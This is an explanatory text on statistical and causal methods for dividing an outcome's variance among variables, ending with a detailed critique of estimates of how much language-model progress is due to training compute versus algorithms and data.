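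The result depends on who the imaginary twin is. Non-identical twins have the same parents, so their genes are similar. Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, shows that with such twins the share is half the usual heritability from twin studies, if the standard model behind those studies is correct, so a heritability of 70% becomes 35%. The imaginary twin could also be a stranger with different parents, or an adopted child with a stranger's genes and the same family.

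To extend this to variables that influence each other, Gao and Zhao need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable is then a function of the variables that point to it and of its own noise, meaning everything else that affects it. They assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent. To find the share of a variable:

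1. Generate a case by drawing all the noise terms and working through the graph from causes to effects.
2. Draw new noise for the variable of interest and keep all the other noise terms.
3. Work through the graph again, so that the change also passes to the variables downstream.
4. Compare the two outcomes with the formula above.

This is the pick-freeze calculation of a total Sobol index, applied to the noise terms instead of the variables. As with total indices, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

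Gao and Zhao use a version of the product example to show how much the graph matters. The data are the same in all three rows of the table. W1 and W2 look like independent coin flips with values of +1 or −1, and Y is their product.

| Causal story | Share of W1 | Share of W2 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 are separate coin flips | 100% | 100% |
| W1 influences W2: W2 = W1 × coin flip | 0% | 100% |
| W2 influences W1: W1 = W2 × coin flip | 100% | 0% |

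In the second row, changing W1 also changes W2, so their product stays the same and W1 has no effect on Y. No amount of data on W1, W2 and Y could show which row is correct. Two analysts with different views of the causes will therefore publish different shares, but readers can see from the graph where they disagree.

Even a correct graph isn't always enough. Suppose that W1 influences Y and nothing else in the graph does. When W1 is −1, Y is −2 or 0 with equal probability, and when W1 is +1, Y is 0 or 2. Two different stories fit:

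- Changing W1 from −1 to +1 adds 2 for everyone. The share of W1 is then 50%.
- The change adds 4 for half of the people, who go from −2 to 2, and nothing for the others, who stay at 0. The share of W1 is then 100%.

The average effect is 2 and CR² is 50% in both stories. A randomized experiment couldn't distinguish them either, because nobody can observe the same person with W1 at both −1 and +1.

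Gao and Zhao get a single answer by assuming comonotonicity, which means that if one person would have a higher outcome than another at one value of W1, their order does not reverse at any other value. Under this assumption, the first story holds and the share is 50%. They admit that the assumption may fail in practice. Without it, the data give only a range for the share, and Zhao notes that the upper limit, which is 100% in several of the examples, is generally not very useful.

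They used the method to explain differences in log income among US adults in 1994 and in 2018, with a graph in which sex and race influence education and all three influence income. Among people aged 40 to 45, education's share rose from 8.9% to 15.7%, and the share for sex fell from 6.2% to 5.4%. Race explained little or nothing in any age group. The share for sex includes its influence through education, so it should be the same whether or not education is in the graph. For people over 60 in 1994, the estimates were 9.5% with race and education in the graph, 10.2% with race only, and 11% with neither. Shapley shares were less stable. However, two other ways of estimating the noise gave considerably different results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the closeness of these three estimates suggests.

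### Reoffending in Broward County

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, apply counterfactual explainability to the COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants. Their outcome is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, whereas earlier analyses tried to reproduce the risk score. In their graph, age group, race and sex influence the number of prior offences and the severity of the charge, and all five variables influence reoffending.

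Age has a share of 12.8%, race 5.0% and sex 3.4%. These add up to 21.2%, but the three together have a share of 16.6%, because the separate shares count interactions more than once. The shares also differ between age groups. Sex has a share of 10.3% among defendants under 25 and 1.9% among those aged 25 to 45, while the share of race rises from 3.5% in the youngest group to 10.0% among those over 45.

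To check how much the results depend on the graph, Xiong and Gao left out one or both of the intermediate variables. They also repeated the main analysis with linear models instead of boosted trees.

| Version | Age | Race | Sex | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main graph | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| Without severity of charge | 13.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Without prior offences | 7.9% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
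| Without either | 9.0% | 5.6% | 3.2% | 12.3% |
| Main graph, linear models | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

Xiong and Gao interpret the fall in age's share, from 12.8% to 9.0%, as a sign that part of age's influence passes through the intermediate variables. Indirect influence can't explain the fall, because age's share includes it in every version. Gao and Zhao prove that the share of a variable with no causes in the graph stays the same when the analyst leaves out intermediate steps, if both graphs describe the same process. More likely reasons are estimation error and the assumption about ranks, which differs between the graphs.

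Age, race and sex rank in the same order in all five versions, but age's share ranges from 3.4% to 13.2%, and the choice of learning algorithm makes more difference than the choice of graph. All five versions also assume that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables. Poverty and policing are obvious candidates, but neither is in the graph. The 5.0% share for race therefore depends on one simplified set of causal assumptions, and it doesn't show how much reoffending would change if courts or police treated people differently.

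### When an experiment replaces the graph

The assumptions are weaker when an experiment randomizes all the variables. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, reanalyse a survey in which 1,396 people in the US repeatedly chose which of two imaginary immigrants to admit. The original researchers had randomized the immigrants' characteristics.

| Characteristic | Share of variance in choices | 95% interval |
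|---|---|---|
| Job plans | 8.8% | 7.5% to 10.2% |
| Education and profession | 5.8% | 4.7% to 6.9% |
| Earlier trips to the US | 3.7% | 2.8% to 4.6% |
| Language | 3.2% | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Job experience | 1.6% | 1.1% to 2.2% |
| Origin and reason for applying | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.1% |
| Gender | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.3% |

Randomization makes the characteristics independent, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which ones influence the others. Zhang and Gao still assume that a respondent's choice is a function of the characteristics plus noise that doesn't depend on them. This can't be exactly true of a yes/no choice, because the noise has to be small when nearly everyone agrees. But Zhao gives the same formula as a lower limit that holds without this assumption, so we can safely read the 8.8% as "at least 8.8%".

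Zhang and Gao also describe the interaction between job plans and job experience as influential, but their estimate is 0.14%, with an interval that includes zero. An experiment can reveal the effect of a variable, but the experimenters decide how much the variable varies. So the shares describe the imaginary immigrants in the survey, and real applicants would have a different mix of job plans and languages. Stratton and Thor measure fit in observational data for this reason.

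### Causal Shapley values and intrinsic contributions

Two related methods use a causal graph but produce shares that add up to the total. Causal Shapley values divide a single prediction using the Shapley formula. The value of a set of variables is the average prediction after an intervention sets them to their values for that case and its effects pass to the variables downstream. An older variant, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only orders of entry in which causes come before their effects.

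Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, resample the noise terms, as Gao and Zhao later did, but divide the result among the variables using the Shapley formula. They aim to credit each variable only with what it adds to the information from its causes. For example, they redraw the part of income that schooling doesn't determine, rather than setting income to a fixed value. Redrawing leaves the usual relation between schooling and income intact, so it never creates impossible combinations. The method can divide variance, entropy or other quantities.

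The credit score example shows how these methods differ. Suppose schooling influences income, both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. The score depends only on income in the first column and only on schooling in the second. In the first four rows, the person is one standard deviation above average in both schooling and income.

| Method | Score uses only income: share of schooling | Score uses only schooling: share of income |
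|---|---|---|
| SHAP, marginal removal | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, conditional removal | 40% | 40% |
| Causal Shapley value | 40% | 0% |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 80% | 0% |
| Intrinsic contribution to the variance | 64% | 0% |

Neither kind of SHAP value accounts for the direction of influence, so both treat the two columns alike. The three methods that use a causal graph give schooling some credit for a score based on income, but give income no credit for a score based on schooling, because a pay rise doesn't change anyone's years at school.

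These three methods give schooling different shares. The asymmetric value credits schooling with all of the income that it produced. The causal Shapley value gives it half as much, because in half of the orders income enters first and schooling then adds nothing. *Causal Shapley Values* presents its method as the more direct and robust way to use causal knowledge, but the graph gives no reason to prefer either share. The 64% differs from the 80% because it is a share of variance, which is in squared units.

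Intrinsic contributions match counterfactual explainability in this example but differ when there are interactions. For the product of two separate coin flips, Janzing and colleagues' method gives each variable 50%, while Gao and Zhao's gives each 100%.

### What each claim requires

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| X accounts for 40% of the explained variance. | Data from the population in question, and a stated method |
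| Changing input X changes the model's output. | Access to the model |
| The average effect of X accounts for 40% of the variance. | An experiment or an equivalent, and the same average effect in the observed population |
| X and its interactions account for 40% of the variance. | A correct causal graph or randomized variables, no unmeasured common causes, and an assumption about how individuals respond |
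| Changing X from one stated value to another would change the outcome by 5 units. | The effect of that particular change, in that population |

A policymaker can use only the last claim to predict what an intervention would do, and that claim isn't a share. It also requires weaker assumptions than the fourth claim, because an average effect doesn't depend on how individual responses at one value of X are paired with those at the other.

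A variable with a large effect can have a small share because the share also depends on how much the variable differs between people. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 20 points in everyone who takes it, and blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 points both among people who take the drug and among those who don't. If a random 1% of the population takes it, the drug explains about 1% of the variance in blood pressure, although giving it to everyone would lower the average by almost 20 points. If a random half takes it, its share is 20%. If everyone takes it, its share is 0%, even though stopping the drug would raise everyone's blood pressure by 20 points.

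## A published case: how much of language-model progress is due to computing power

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they have improved greatly since 2022. Developers now train them with far more computing power, or compute, and with better methods and data. The share of this progress due to compute matters to companies and governments because many developers can copy a published method, but few can pay for the largest training runs.

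Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give both 32% and 88% as the share of language-model progress due to computing power. Both figures come from the same regression, and both are correct.

### One regression for 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing gives 0. They estimated each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, as 6 times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments used to train it. For leading proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they had to rely on outside estimates of both numbers.

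Their regression is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 · log10(compute) + period + developer + model.

The period term depends on which of three periods the model came out in. The developer term has one value for each of ten major developers and each of three groups of smaller ones. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Since the terms add up on this scale, we can express each one as a multiple of compute. The last period has an effect of 0.692 compared with the first. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 0.88 powers of ten, or a factor of 7.5, so a model from the first period would need 7.5 times as much compute to match one from the last. Among the major developers, the factor relative to small developers is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. Within the same developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one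 at the 90th.

### Why compute gets both 32% and 88%

The 32% is compute's share of the total variance in a Shapley split of the regression's R-squared of 0.526 (the LMG share). Developer and period together account for about 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute accounts for 61% of the explained variance. Among the 122 models from major developers, it accounts for 45% of the total variance.

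The 88% figure is for a single model, GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. For each model, they added up the terms of the regression and calculated compute's share of the sum. That share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The 32% is a share of the differences between models (dispersion importance), while the 77% and 88% are shares of one model's level (level importance). Most of the 809 models are far from the top, and much of the difference between them comes from fine-tuning, specialization and the developer's skill. GPT-4.5 is unusual mainly for its compute, which was about 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. If every developer had used that much compute, it would explain 0% of the variance, but its share of GPT-4.5's level could still be 88%.

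### The choice of zero point

A variable's share of a level depends on which value the analyst treats as zero, as with the ages of the Mexican children. Here the share also depends on the unit, because the regression uses the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of GPT-4.5's compute is 27.6 if compute is measured in FLOP, but 9.6 if it is measured in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Mertens and colleagues don't state their zero point for compute, but their published coefficients reproduce both the 77% and the 88% if it is 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table shows what the same coefficients give for other zero points. Its second column is the score that the regression predicts at each zero point for a small developer's model in the first period.

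| Compute counted from | Predicted score at that point | Compute's share, Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | practically 0% | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.1% | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1% | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³·⁹ FLOP (Llama 2 70B) | 10% | 0% | 74% |

The regression makes the same predictions in every row. The 88% is therefore a share of the distance, in log-odds, between GPT-4.5 and a hypothetical model that scores 0.1%. The developer terms also have a zero point, and moving it from the small developers to Microsoft would change compute's shares in the second row to 100% and 105%. Moving a zero point doesn't affect the 32%, because it changes only the regression's constant.

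The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the 80–90% as a share of "performance differences", and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, attributes it to "scale alone". Readers of either can't tell that the figure depends on a starting point.

A better calculation in the paper's appendix compares the two top models directly and needs no zero point for compute. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the model term −1.3. Compute therefore accounts for about 115% of the rise. The model term is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

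The 115% still depends on the slope of 0.789. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. GPT-4.5 is certainly in the larger half, and with that half's slope, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or 68%. Each half has only 61 models, so neither slope is very precise. Compute is the largest contributor whether its share is 68% or 115%.

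Compute can even have a negative share if progress means reaching the same score with less compute. Among the major developers, the first model to score at least 15% used 10²³·¹ FLOP, while the smallest later model to do so used 10²¹·⁴, a fiftieth as much. The fall in compute subtracted 1.4 from the log-odds, and shared progress (+0.7) and the developer (+0.8) made up for it. Some of the developers' advantage may itself come from compute, since Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" in it. These are larger models whose output helps train a smaller one, and the smaller model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used for the teacher.

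### Earlier splits between pairs of models

Earlier studies also used the Shapley formula, but to divide the improvement from one real model to another. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied programs that classify photographs. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stood for the quality of the algorithms. Between AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012, and the much later ViT-H/14, they attributed 44% of the predicted gain in accuracy to compute, 44% to algorithms and 12% to data.

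In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring progress by how well the models predict the next word. They attribute 60–95% of the gains to scaling compute through larger models and more data, and 5–40% to algorithms.

| From | To | Compute and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | ResNeXt-101 | 29% | 71% |
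| AlexNet (images) | ViT-H/14 | 56% | 44% |
| ResNeXt-101 (images) | BiT-L | 75% | 25% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 (text) | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 (text) | GPT-3, 2021 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 (text) | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

Comparing two real models avoids the arbitrary zero point, but the shares then depend on which models are chosen. In the language-model comparisons, algorithms account for a smaller share of progress when both models are recent. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because compute grew faster, rather than because algorithms improved more slowly.

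Their paper also gives a second split, in which compute has a smaller share. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by 22,000, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. These factors are about 10^4.3 and 10^6, so compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten, or 58%. This split divides the logarithm of "effective compute" instead of the improvement in prediction.

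"Algorithms" here also includes better training data, which Ho and colleagues can't separate from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, attempts this separation for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs about 600 times less to train. Its rough guesses are a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizing the software for the hardware, and 8 from better data. On a log scale, data would account for 33% of the saving and learning algorithms for 25%. Nobody has measured these factors separately, so they show only that such a split is plausible.

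### Improvements that overlap

All these splits assume that algorithmic progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, regardless of what other improvements are in place. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without certain improvements. They measured each improvement by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same loss.

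The study compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with an LSTM, its predecessor. The product of the separately measured gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. On a log scale, the separate gains add up to 149% of the combined gain, much as attributable fractions can sum to more than 100%.

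The excess comes from four refinements that developers made to the transformer after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one refinement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit. Removing refinements one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

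### Improvements that grow with scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on compute. In the experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

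Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute of notable models in 2023 and reconstructed a total algorithmic gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352 times. A further 3.7 times comes from a correction in 2022 to the usual rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which also matters more at larger scales. Together these two changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. (This has nothing to do with the 88% for GPT-4.5. It is a share of algorithmic progress, and it belongs to changes that need a lot of compute to pay off.)

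A simplified example shows how this affects the split between compute and algorithms. Suppose that a new method is worth 10 times as much compute at a small scale and 1,000 times as much at a scale a million times larger. Moving from the old method at the small scale to the new method at the large scale then multiplies effective compute by 10⁹. Of these nine powers of ten, six come from scale alone, one comes from the method alone, and two require both. Measured in powers of ten, the method's share of the gain is 11% if it enters first, 33% if it enters second, and 22% under the Shapley rule.

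Analysts often unintentionally attribute the joint part to algorithms. In a hypothetical case from the 2026 essay on algorithmic progress, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only train larger ones until 2025. If the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold algorithmic gain after 2018, although the algorithms had not changed. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation ignores such dependence on scale. They also tried formulas in which the effect of scale changes over time, and these fitted the data about as well as their main one.

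The reconstruction has its own weakness because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformers had 29 million adjustable values. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it, so that conclusion is safer than the 3,360 figure or the exact 88%.

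### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model analysts use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time and that they credit with a twofold efficiency gain. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

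The share of progress credited to computing power also depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the compute needed to classify 60% of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% it halved every 0.7 months. Early models could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all the credit for reaching it goes to algorithms.

This also limits what the study of 809 models can show about algorithms. Nearly all language models were already transformers by late 2022, so the study's starting point already includes the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' list. The regression assumes that later progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope for compute between periods. But the estimated slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and the margin of error on this change is about 0.38,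 so a large increase is still possible.

### Does compute cause the progress?

Mertens and colleagues call 80–90% of top performance "a consequence of these models' large and increasing compute". This is a causal claim, but compute was not randomly assigned to the models.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that developers can test a method on small models before deciding how much compute to give it. If they give the most compute to their best methods, a regression will attribute part of the gains from those methods to compute, which is a form of confounding. The developer terms in the regression correct for a company being consistently better than others, but not for a company saving its largest training runs for its best ideas.

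Suppose each tenfold increase in compute coincides with a doubling of the method's efficiency that isn't recorded in the data. The true slope would then be 0.61 instead of 0.79, and compute's contribution to the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would fall from 2.9 points to 2.2.

The bias can also go the other way, because a company with much better methods may lead without spending as much. Whitfill simulated both cases for the amount of training data, using the dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, more data also reduces the loss much faster than Ho and colleagues estimate (an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.04). Taken at face value, this means that Ho and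 colleagues overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold and understated the contribution of scaling. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways.

A second problem is that compute helps produce the algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and found that the compute required doubled every year among those that took significant resources to develop. Denain and Wu point out that companies also use compute to generate data and to train models they never release, and that the FLOP count of the final run includes none of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which compute makes models more capable and those models help improve the next generation's algorithms. A company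 that lost half of its compute would therefore also lose some of its algorithmic progress, which the split counts as a separate contribution.

Mertens and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Experiments have established that more compute improves a model when the method stays the same, so only the size of the effect is in doubt. Their Shapley shares hardly changed when they used finer time periods or a different transformation of the scores. On a mathematics test, compute's share of the top model's level was similar, at 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. The top models' compute grew 5,000-fold, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5, so only a very large bias could reverse their order. Their conclusion that compute contributed most to the rise in top scores up to early 2025 is probably right, but the 88% figure does not strengthen it.

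They go further and argue that a lasting lead is unlikely without ever more compute. Their main analysis leaves out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute this takes. When they included ten such models, progress at the top depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the new training techniques behind these models can replace about nine tenths of the compute in the main phase of training, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models usually gain in a year.

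Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the algorithms. Researchers have done a simple version of such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. According to Ho and colleagues, solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. For language models, the equivalent would include training an LSTM with as much compute as GPT-4.5, which would be very expensive and produce a model that nobody wants to use.
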